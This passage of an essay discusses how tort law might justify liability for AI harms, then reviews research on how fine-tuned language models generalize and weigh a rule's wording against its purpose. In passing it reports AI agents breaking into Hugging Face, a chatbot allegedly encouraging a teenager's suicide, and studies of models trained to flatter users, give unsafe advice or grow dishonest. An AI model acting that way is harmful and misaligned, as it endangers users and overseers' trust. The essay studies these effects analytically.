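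Its drafters describe the aim as a "fair apportionment of risk," which is consistent with all three justifications, so the individual provisions are more informative. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm this causes, and it stays responsible after the sale for as long as it can supply updates. These provisions put the cost on whoever controls the software, which fits the deterrence justification. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In that case nobody did wrong and no threat of damages would have prevented the harm, so only the compensation justification supports making the manufacturer pay.

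Member states may restrict that defense. According to the product liability lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, which brings Finnish law closer to the goal of compensating victims. If there is no liable company or the liable one is insolvent, the directive also lets states pay victims from a fund, preferably one that uses no public money.

Victims would struggle to prove a defect if they had to explain how a neural network works. Judges must therefore presume the defect, or its link to the injury, when the victim has shown that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden left the word "excessive" out of their proposals, which may make the presumption easier to get.

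The new rules cover products that go on the market after December 8, 2026, and national laws are due on December 9. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs by September. Germany published its law on October 27, but Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee has backed a law that would take effect on January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*).

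The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for such rules again, while a center-right member who had led work on amending the AI Act argued that the Act was enough. A Green member compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The product directive already treats AI much like the charger when it causes death or injury. The directive does not by itself cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses, so a new law would make the most difference for those harms.

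### Tesla, Character.AI and OpenAI in court

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a human driver was plainly at fault, but the carmaker could also have done something about his behavior. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. His car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked SUV. Jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

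Tesla blamed only the driver, McGee, and argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers," as quoted by Carscoops. But corrective justice allows for more than one wrongdoer, and the jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Deterrence is another reason to make Tesla pay. The danger to his own life had not kept McGee's eyes on the road, so the threat of damages probably wouldn't have either, but Tesla could change how all its cars respond to a distracted driver.

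The justifications differ more clearly over the size of the award. Jurors awarded $42.6 million to compensate the victims and $200 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages go beyond any loss, so neither compensation nor Weinrib's version of corrective justice supports them. Deterrence can justify them, on the theory that a company that usually escapes paying should pay more when a court does hold it liable. The total award, about 5.7 times the compensation, would be right on this theory if Tesla paid in only about 18 percent of the cases in which it should. But the legal argument was about blame, with Tesla denying that it had shown "reckless disregard for human life," a phrase Carscoops quotes from the company's argument under Florida law.

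A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarizes a business coalition's brief, which objects to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features." The coalition is in effect asking the court to compare Tesla with its rivals, and Hand's opinion about the tugs answers this well.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had encouraged him. No employee had chosen the chatbot's words, so any blame had to concern earlier decisions about the product and who could use it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Garcia argued for strict liability, which requires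 no proof of carelessness. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) cites the court's 2025 ruling as a sign that American judges will examine a chatbot's design much as they examine the design of other products.

Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases, with no admission of liability in the court filings. A settlement can compensate a family and may make other companies more careful. It does less for corrective justice, because nobody has established that the companies did wrong and therefore owed the money.

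*Walters v. OpenAI* concerned whether a company is at fault for releasing a program that it knows will make some false statements. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist was suspicious and confirmed within 90 minutes that the summary was wrong. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, according to ABA Journal. Walters had argued that releasing such a program was negligent in itself. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, since OpenAI would have to pay for any mistake "no matter the care it took" (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog).

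All three justifications support that result. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, so there was no loss to repair or compensate. He also did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to prevent errors industry-leading, so the court had no evidence that the company had neglected a worthwhile precaution.

Walters's lawsuit would have been a separating case if his employer had believed the summary and fired him. A reporter who made up the accusation would certainly be at fault, but OpenAI might still have taken every precaution worth its cost, like the company with the $60 million repair. Cason compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher in its position. Eric Goldman's blog points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard, and so will probably always meet it. The European directive would not help Walters either, because it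 does not cover damage to a reputation.

### Risky agents without intentions

Defamation law often depends on what the speaker knew, and it makes little sense to ask what ChatGPT knew about Walters. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law treat AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions. The people and companies that design and use a program would be responsible for it under *objective standards*, which measure conduct regardless of anyone's state of mind. Where a law requires intention, judges would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

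Ayres and Balkin begin with why the law considers states of mind. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This protects public debate, because people would say less if they had to pay for every honest mistake. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and will not fall silent out of fear. They are right about the program, but a company worried about damages may make it refuse to discuss living people at all, which would leave users with less information. Ayres and Balkin do consider listeners' interests, but answer that the law doesn't excuse a person's deliberate lies just because somebody might want to hear them. The comparison is weaker for honest mistakes, which the law often excuses to protect debate.

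The proposal is most useful when a program does something that would be intentional if a person did it. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. If no engineer wanted the break-in, a rule that depended on human intention might leave nobody liable. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) goes further than Ayres and Balkin. It cites experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, and lists factors for deciding when to treat such conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the program a legal person.

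Two parts of Ayres and Balkin's proposal conflict in the driving example. They write that people should generally not be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. That favors the widow, since a human driver would have had to avoid the man with the ladder. But they also compare careless training to a defective design, which American courts often judge by weighing risks against benefits. That favors the company, because the repair costs more than it saves. The same conflict appears in their discussion of defamation, where they reject comparing a language model with a journalist and ask only whether its designers took reasonable care.

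A corrective-justice theorist would accept objective standards, which negligence law has used since the haystack case. She would object to Ayres and Balkin's aim of making companies "internalize the costs of the risks they impose on society," because a company can create a risk, and even cause a death, without wronging anyone. She would also question the analogy with employers, who pay because an employee did wrong. If a program cannot do wrong, its owner can be liable only for the owner's own wrongdoing.

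Her best reply is probably that the wrong lies in the company's decision to replace a person with a machine. Drivers owe care to the people around them, and a company that replaces the driver could take over the same duty, however much it costs to meet. This would give the widow her claim and fit Ayres and Balkin's principle about replacing humans. It would not help much when the machine does something no human has done before, because the company would have no established duty to take over.

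Companies may also argue that they could not have foreseen how an opaque system would cause harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a new or obscure chain of causes should not excuse them. Both justifications can support that position if the general danger was obvious. A developer that lets an agent control machinery can expect that the machinery may crush someone, and can pay for guards and an emergency stop without knowing which error will cause the accident. If the kind of harm was itself unforeseeable, neither justification gives a reason to make the developer pay, and the victim would have to rely on insurance or a public fund.

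## What a model learns from verdicts that fit both justifications

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on 10,000 old negligence verdicts, nearly all about human drivers who had looked away from the road. A user then asks it who should pay for the death of the man with the ladder, whom a driving system killed because of a fault that would have cost $60 million to repair. The model could have learned any of several things from the verdicts, and they lead to different answers in this case.

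| What the model might have learned | Verdict on the company |
|---|---|
| The wording: "a driver who fails to pay attention must compensate the people he hits" | Not liable, since there was no driver |
| Corrective justice | Liable |
| Deterrence | Not liable |
| A mixture of the two justifications | Depends on how the user tells the story |
| Whatever the graders approve of | Depends on the graders |

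A model that learns a mixture of the two justifications might follow corrective justice when the user describes the widow and deterrence when the user lists repair costs. The people or models that grade the answers may also reward qualities that are irrelevant to both justifications, such as sympathy or a confident tone.

### Why more of the same verdicts cannot decide

Let A be the hypothesis that the verdicts follow corrective justice, and B the hypothesis that they follow deterrence. Bayes' rule shows how the odds between them should change after someone sees data D:

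P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

P(A) / P(B) is the odds of A against B before seeing the data. P(D | A) is the probability of getting exactly these verdicts if A is true, so the ratio in the first brackets measures how much more probable they are under A than under B.

Suppose one label in ten is wrong at random. When a driver reading her phone hits someone, hypotheses A and B both give the verdict "liable," so that label has a probability of 0.9 under each. A mistaken "not liable" has a probability of 0.1 under each. For either label, the ratio of its probability under A to its probability under B is 1, so the odds between the hypotheses don't change. If the odds were 4 to 1 for A before training, they are still 4 to 1 after 10,000 such cases.

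If the training data also includes the ladder case with the label "not liable," that label must be a mistake under A, which has a probability of 0.1. Under B the label has a probability of 0.9. The odds of A to B become 4/1 × 0.1/0.9, or 4 to 9, and the probability of A drops from 80 percent to about 31 percent. Another example like it would bring A below 5 percent, which is why exceptions like *Hester* can have such a large effect.

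An exception is weaker evidence if people distrust it. Taft, for example, had a special explanation for each older case that favored privacy. If labels on unusual cases are wrong 40 percent of the time, the same example lowers the odds for A only from 4:1 to 8:3, so A is still more likely.

Unlike either justification, the hypothesis that the verdicts follow the graders' approval also predicts the graders' consistent mistakes. Suppose the graders tend to rule against rich defendants, even careful ones. Each verdict against a careful rich defendant has a probability of 0.1 under A but perhaps 0.9 under the approval hypothesis, so it multiplies the odds of that hypothesis over A by nine. More routine data could therefore teach a model its graders' prejudices without helping to settle which justification it follows.

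The argument applies only when two hypotheses predict every training verdict equally well. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models that could answer correctly in training either by applying an abstract rule or by remembering which role each token (a word or symbol) usually played. The researchers then reversed the roles. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if each token had always kept its role in training, but models trained on a larger vocabulary still applied the rule. A likely reason is that a list of remembered roles needs a new entry for every token, while the rule stays the same length. Similarly, training on a wide variety of routine accidents could stop a model from relying on particular words. That variety would not help the model choose between corrective justice and deterrence, because both already cover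 every new routine case without any addition.

### Data that never vary in the way that matters

The old driving verdicts differ in speed, weather and injuries, but in nearly all of them driving attentively would have cost the driver very little. To judge a case where that cost rises to $60 million, a model must do what the philosopher Ord calls *hyperpolation* in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). If the known cases are points along a straight line drawn on a sheet of paper, interpolation estimates values between the points, and extrapolation estimates values further along the line. Hyperpolation estimates values elsewhere on the sheet, in a direction in which the data never varied.

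Ord shows that this is sometimes possible. The curve √(x² + 1) is the slice of the cone √(x² + y²) at y = 1. The cone's formula is simpler, so someone who had seen only the slice would have a reason to guess the cone.

Another of Ord's examples is closer to the problem with justifications. The curve cos(√(x² + 400)) is a slice, along a straight line, through a pattern of circular ripples. The center of the ripples could lie 20 units away on either side of the line. Both patterns have exactly the same values along the line, so no number of measurements there can tell them apart. If nothing else favors one side, Ord suggests treating the two as equally likely. A single measurement away from the line would usually distinguish them.

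Ord asks whether a few new examples just off the line would help a machine learning system much. An earlier video game experiment suggests that they can. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, in which a player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a reward. They rewarded only getting the coin, but it was at the far right in all 100,000 training levels, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

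When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the network still avoided the obstacles skillfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, though it sometimes got the coin on the way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained network got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a program that only chose among moves to the right got it in 55.50 percent, so most of the network's successes were probably luck.

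Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Even a 2 percent share made the network much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares worked better. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that varying the coin's position within only the last fifth of each training level was enough for the network to find it anywhere.

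Separating cases were less effective in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then varied the cheese's position within larger and larger regions around that corner. The network kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though it missed some rewards by doing so. A few separating cases that closely resemble the old ones may therefore be enough for one task but not for another.

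### What sets the starting odds

When the training data fit both justifications equally well, what a model learns depends on their relative odds before training. In machine learning, a system's *inductive bias* is its tendency to favor some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well.

Simplicity is one source of bias, because a network often learns a rule more easily when it takes less information to represent. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that a preference for simplicity does not distinguish the method developers intended from a shorter one that merely fits the training data. In its experiments, models that learned to reason over a whole text did well on problems like those in training, but their performance collapsed on problems that were only modestly longer.

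Simplicity may do even less to separate corrective justice from deterrence, because both are coherent and lawyers have had a long time to make them so. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports what small language models learned when correct answers competed with wrong ones. On a measure where 50 percent means no preference, the largest model scored 59.4 percent in favor of the correct answers when the errors were random, and 50.1 percent when all the errors followed one coherent rule. These models had at most 86 million parameters and may behave differently from current ones, but the result makes sense, because a consistent false rule can be as easy to learn as the true one.

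Networks can also be biased toward features that are easier to extract from their input. In a variant of the maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned the color rather than the shape, although the reward had not favored either. Court opinions usually mention whether officers entered a house, but a reader has to infer what the people inside expected to keep private. A model trained only on search cases might therefore learn the property justification more easily.

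Pretraining can change which features a model prefers. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied this with RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They fine-tuned it to sort sentences into two groups that differed in two ways. For instance, every sentence in one group might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the," while sentences in the other group had neither feature. They then tested the model on sentences with only one of the two features. They made 20 of these tasks, each pairing a grammatical feature with a superficial one, and compared models pretrained on between one million and about 30 billion words.

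Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words preferred grammatical features fairly regularly, and even it often chose the superficial ones. The other models mostly preferred superficial features, although separate tests showed that nearly all of them could detect the grammatical ones. The models needed far less text to learn to detect grammatical features than to learn to prefer them.

Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the training sentences with separating ones that favored grammar. A model pretrained on a billion words switched to grammar at a share between 0.1 and 0.3 percent. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3 and 1 percent, and a model pretrained on one million words never fully switched. In one task, 10 separating sentences out of 10,000 were enough for the model with the most pretraining.

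### Knowing a justification and acting on it

Current language models are trained on far more text than RoBERTa was, including the writings of Taft and Brandeis and many law review articles. They can explain both readings of the Fourth Amendment when asked, but this doesn't mean they use either justification to reach a verdict.

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the difference with invented characters. One, Ducky, explains science in the playful style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The researchers trained two models on 1,000 documents about Ducky, mixed with ordinary web text. Afterward, neither model discouraged friendships when asked relevant questions. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 1,000 answers in the rubber-duck style, none of which mentioned friendship, and both began urging users to drift away from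 their friends. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on models that had not been trained on the Ducky documents.

Across three characters and two models, the untrained behavior appeared in 23 to 93 percent of responses, up from zero after training on the documents alone. It appeared in at most 10 percent when the researchers fine-tuned a model on a similar behavior that the documents had not linked to the character, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics. Links could also form a chain. When other documents described a character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky, fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style led one model to recommend whisky in 64 percent of responses, although no document had paired whisky with rubber ducks.

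If real documents work the same way, pretraining text could influence which justification a model follows after fine-tuning. Judges who write about trespass as Taft did also tend to hold other views, such as that Congress should deal with new technology. Fine-tuning a model on trespass verdicts might bring out those views too, and so lead it to a particular answer about the wiretap. This guess is based on experiments with invented characters who each had two striking habits. Real legal writing is much messier, and the same judge may use different justifications in different cases.

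The experiments also suggest that the choice can change after training ends. Hahm and colleagues got the model to show the behavior it had not been fine-tuned on in about half of its responses, just by instructing it to. A user who asks a question in terms of property might likewise bring out the property justification.

### Where training differs from Bayes' rule

An ideal Bayesian keeps both hypotheses and their odds, so at odds of 4 to 1 for A it would report 80 percent confidence in A. Training a network produces one set of parameters, and small details of the procedure can determine which set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple epidemic model. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast each infected person spreads the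 disease and D is how many days they stay infectious.

Early data show this rate but not β or D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days and a β of 0.7 with a D of two days both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 30 percent of the population would be infected at once in the first epidemic and less than 5 percent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the method of small adjustments also used to train neural networks, and the forecast depended on the value of D they happened to start from.

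They found the same problem in much larger systems. They trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples. The networks averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten networks that diagnosed eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data.

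Their experiment on language is closest to the problem with verdicts. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent on ordinary text. They then tested the versions on sentences about people with various occupations, in which grammar alone settled the answer. Some versions relied much more than others on whether men or women usually do the job. Across the versions, the correlation between answers and actual employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

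Bayes' rule also gives the same result whatever order the data arrive in, and a little more data of the same kind should not reverse that result. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that language models are less stable. They tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in one pretraining run. One prompt contained three solved problems, 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, followed by the unsolved problem 68 − 60. The examples fit both "do the arithmetic," which gives 8 for the new problem, and "add one to the last answer," which gives 4.

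The 32-billion-parameter model OLMo3 solved 81 percent of such problems after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests hardly changed. Larger models did the arithmetic more often, but they had the same trouble with harder tasks. Wen and colleagues think that different methods compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training text may determine which one the model uses.

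Such differences can persist after fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned several checkpoints to write insecure computer code, which often makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became more harmful on such questions, but others became slightly safer. Two versions of a model that agree on every routine accident might therefore disagree about the widow, even after fine-tuning on the same verdicts.

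Finally, the 4-to-9 calculation assumes that the learner makes full use of the separating example. In gradient training, one example among 10,000 slightly changes billions of parameters, and a network can memorize it without changing its answer to similar cases. The most extensively pretrained RoBERTa needed about ten separating sentences in 10,000 for one task, and models with less pretraining needed more. The calculation shows which examples are informative, but it doesn't show how many a developer would need.

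A trained system may not even contain one consistent answer. One part of the CoinRun player chose actions, and another estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the reward estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When they made the wall passable, the part that chose actions moved the player straight through it all 114 times the player got there. The two parts had trained together on the same rewards, but they had learned different substitutes for the coin.

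### How narrow fine-tuning spreads

Training examples affect more than the cases they resemble. Fine-tuning a model on traffic accident cases may also change what it says about copyright or politics, and recent studies have measured how far such changes spread.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. He trained one on 98 examples in which it named a team from a coastal American state as its favorite, and the other on 99 examples in which it named a Southern team. He expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. He then asked both to rate their agreement with nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9.

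Both copies changed in similar ways, without a clear political direction. They supported both gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. The original rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, but both copies occasionally gave a 1. When asked to explain such answers, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense.

Terry suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original usually declined to do, or may have become less coherent. If so, the features the two sets of examples shared mattered more than the regional difference he was studying. One copy of each kind and nine questions are too few to settle this. Still, the results suggest that 10,000 short, confident verdicts might teach a model to answer briefly and confidently, either in addition to a justification or instead of one.

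How an answer is written can affect a model more than what it says. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and cars. When the answers were merely wrong, the models showed almost no intent to harm people on other questions. Answers written in the voice of a malicious character made the models markedly more malicious in general, while barely changing their scores on a test of general knowledge. The same verdicts might therefore affect a model differently if the judge sounds contemptuous of accident victims than if the language is neutral.

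Sometimes the spread follows a regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users in one domain, such as medicine, then measured how often they did so in others, such as home repairs. If p is the rate in the training domain and q the rate in another domain, they found that approximately

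Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. For each pair of domains, one line fitted all five models reasonably well. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so when the unsafe advice spread less, the model had usually also learned it less well in the training domain.

Training only some of a network's layers could change the slope. For unsafe medical advice and home repairs, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the three earliest layers and 0.37 when they trained only the three latest. If α were −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 90 percent of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 42 percent of the time if the early layers were trained and 30 percent if the late ones were. The training examples were the same, so Bayes' rule doesn't explain the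 difference.

Whichever layers were trained, a model that flattered users about legal questions flattered them about equally often on the other topics. This is a reason to take the hypothesis about graders seriously, because a habit of telling people what they like to hear in routine cases would probably carry over to separating cases.

The training method matters too. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened each of 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, in three models and measured the effect on the other 23. One of the unwelcome effects was that fine-tuning on examples of cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests.

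One study compared fine-tuning on written examples with reinforcement learning, in which another model scored the answers for the same trait. The side effects of fine-tuning on examples were similar across models, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation between the side effects of fine-tuning and those of reinforcement learning was only 0.42. The two methods supply slightly different evidence, since one provides answers to copy and the other provides scores. Still, a developer who changed the method but kept the same goal could get a model that behaves differently in cases where the two justifications lead to different verdicts.

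Researchers are not yet good at predicting these effects by reading the training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behavior in unrelated ways, and found 6,575 of them. They showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and asked which behavior each would cause. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 percent of the time.

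The search favored datasets whose effects were hard to guess, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict. But datasets can also have surprising effects by accident. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

Language models are less accurate at predicting the size of many effects at once. When Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 forecast how strengthening each trait would change the others, its best forecasts had a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the actual changes. The results of running the same fine-tuning on a different model predicted those changes better.

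A developer could add separating cases to the training data, provided someone had decided the right verdicts, or could train the model on reasons as well as verdicts. The developer could also use existing methods to list the rival hypotheses and ask people which one they meant. A high score on routine accidents won't show whether any of these worked. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behavior that matters, which here means asking the finished model about the man with the ladder.

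## How current models decide when a rule's wording and its purpose conflict

Researchers have mostly tested finished models on a simpler conflict than the one over the man with the ladder. In these tests, a rule's wording leads to one verdict and its purpose to another, and the question often states the purpose. The model doesn't have to choose between two justifications. The results still matter for separating cases, because a model that sticks to the wording may follow neither justification.

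### No vehicles in the park

The standard example in legal philosophy is a rule against taking vehicles into a public park, which H. L. A. Hart introduced in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. The rule plainly forbids cars, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it forbids bicycles or roller skates, so a judge has to decide on other grounds, such as the rule's purpose.

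Lon Fuller replied in the same volume that judges need to consider a rule's purpose even in core cases. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but a memorial seems harmless. Fuller also described a ban on sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright while he waits for a delayed train, and another has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The wording covers only the first man, though the ban was probably meant only for people like the second.

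A defender of Hart can answer that the truck breaks the rule but officials should make an exception. Experimenters avoid part of this dispute by asking only whether someone broke the rule.

In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022), a set of studies with 5,794 participants, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues found that most people decide by a rule's wording when it conflicts with the rule's purpose. This tendency was much stronger in some of the 15 places they studied than in others, because people's moral opinion of the act influenced their verdicts to different degrees. Legal experts set their moral opinions aside more than laypeople did.

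Hannikainen and colleagues had pairs of people play a game that rewarded them for reaching the same verdict without communicating. The players followed the rules' literal meaning more closely than people who had no such incentive. Two strangers may disagree about the purpose of a rule against vehicles in a park, but both can see whether a truck is there. Predictability can therefore be a justification for following the wording of almost any rule.

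### Models given the same kind of case

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025, updated August 2026) tested how language models and 115 people applied the park rule and three others. Each rule had a story for every combination of violating or respecting its wording and its purpose. One rule banned dogs from a restaurant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers, and its stories involved a noisy dog, a well-behaved service dog, a squawking parrot, and a customer with no animal. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person had broken the rule.

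Models might have read the published stories and people's answers to them, so the researchers also wrote matching new stories. By January 2025 they had tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. Wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings. Breaking the wording raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points in the published stories and 2.8 in the new ones. It raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points in the published stories and 2.6 to 3.5 in the new ones. The researchers had not expected the new stories to make either group less literal, so this shared change is hard to explain as memorization.

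They then tested Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash with different instructions and with the rating scale reversed. The wording mattered more than the purpose in every variation, but both counted. The models' average ratings had a median correlation of 0.91 with people's.

The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, came out by early July 2026. Reasoning for longer before answering made little difference to most of them, but it made Claude Sonnet 5 less literal. Breaking a rule's wording raised its share of "broke the rule" answers by 79 percentage points at the lowest reasoning setting and 69 at the highest. People became more literal with more time. In the human study that supplied the stories, the increase was 48 points when people had to answer within four seconds and 66 when they had to wait 15 seconds.

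The experiments show that models can use a rule's purpose as well as its wording when the question supplies both. But each story gives only one purpose, so the experiments don't show what a model would do if the restaurant owner might have been worried about either noise or dog hair.

### Precedent and sympathy

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2025) reports a more realistic experiment, in which GPT-4o decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed the original version, and 31 US federal judges and a group of law students had taken part in it. The materials portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or did not. Someone who followed only the law would consider the precedent and ignore the portrayal.

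GPT-4o and the students responded to precedent more than to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

This is weaker evidence of a preference for wording than it may seem. A defendant's likability has little to do with why the law punishes war crimes, so a judge who cared only about the law's purpose would ignore it too.

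Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case about a passenger hurt in a car accident while a friend was driving, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a fixed rule or a more flexible standard. GPT-5 gave the correct answer every time. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner said the judges had been inconsistent in a case about which jurisdiction's law applied and had sometimes made mistakes, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* But an answer can be scored as correct only if the law settles the case, and it doesn't when two justifications conflict.

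Posner argues that models learn the "official story" of law from judges' opinions, which present decisions as the result of formal reasoning and leave out other motives. If he is right, pretraining could make a model read rules literally.

Models' decisions also depend on their instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would decide made them somewhat less rigid, although similar prompts had not done so for Posner and Saran.

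The models that judged the park and restaurant stories balanced wording and purpose, but nobody had told them to decide by one or the other. A literal verdict from a model told to "apply the law" is therefore poor evidence of how it would decide without that instruction.

### Answers that change with the phrasing

Some changes to a prompt affect a model's answer even though no lawyer would consider them relevant. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein demonstrate this in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) with a dispute over a prenuptial agreement. The agreement measured the length of the marriage from the wedding until either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing, and filed again several years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

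In an earlier article, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman found that OpenAI's davinci-003 gave the word "second" more than 100 times the probability of "first" in its answer. Under the same conditions, the later gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct favored "first" by more than 2 to 1. Its preference also depended on how its sentence began. "First" was twice as likely as "second" in "the ___ filing," but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing."

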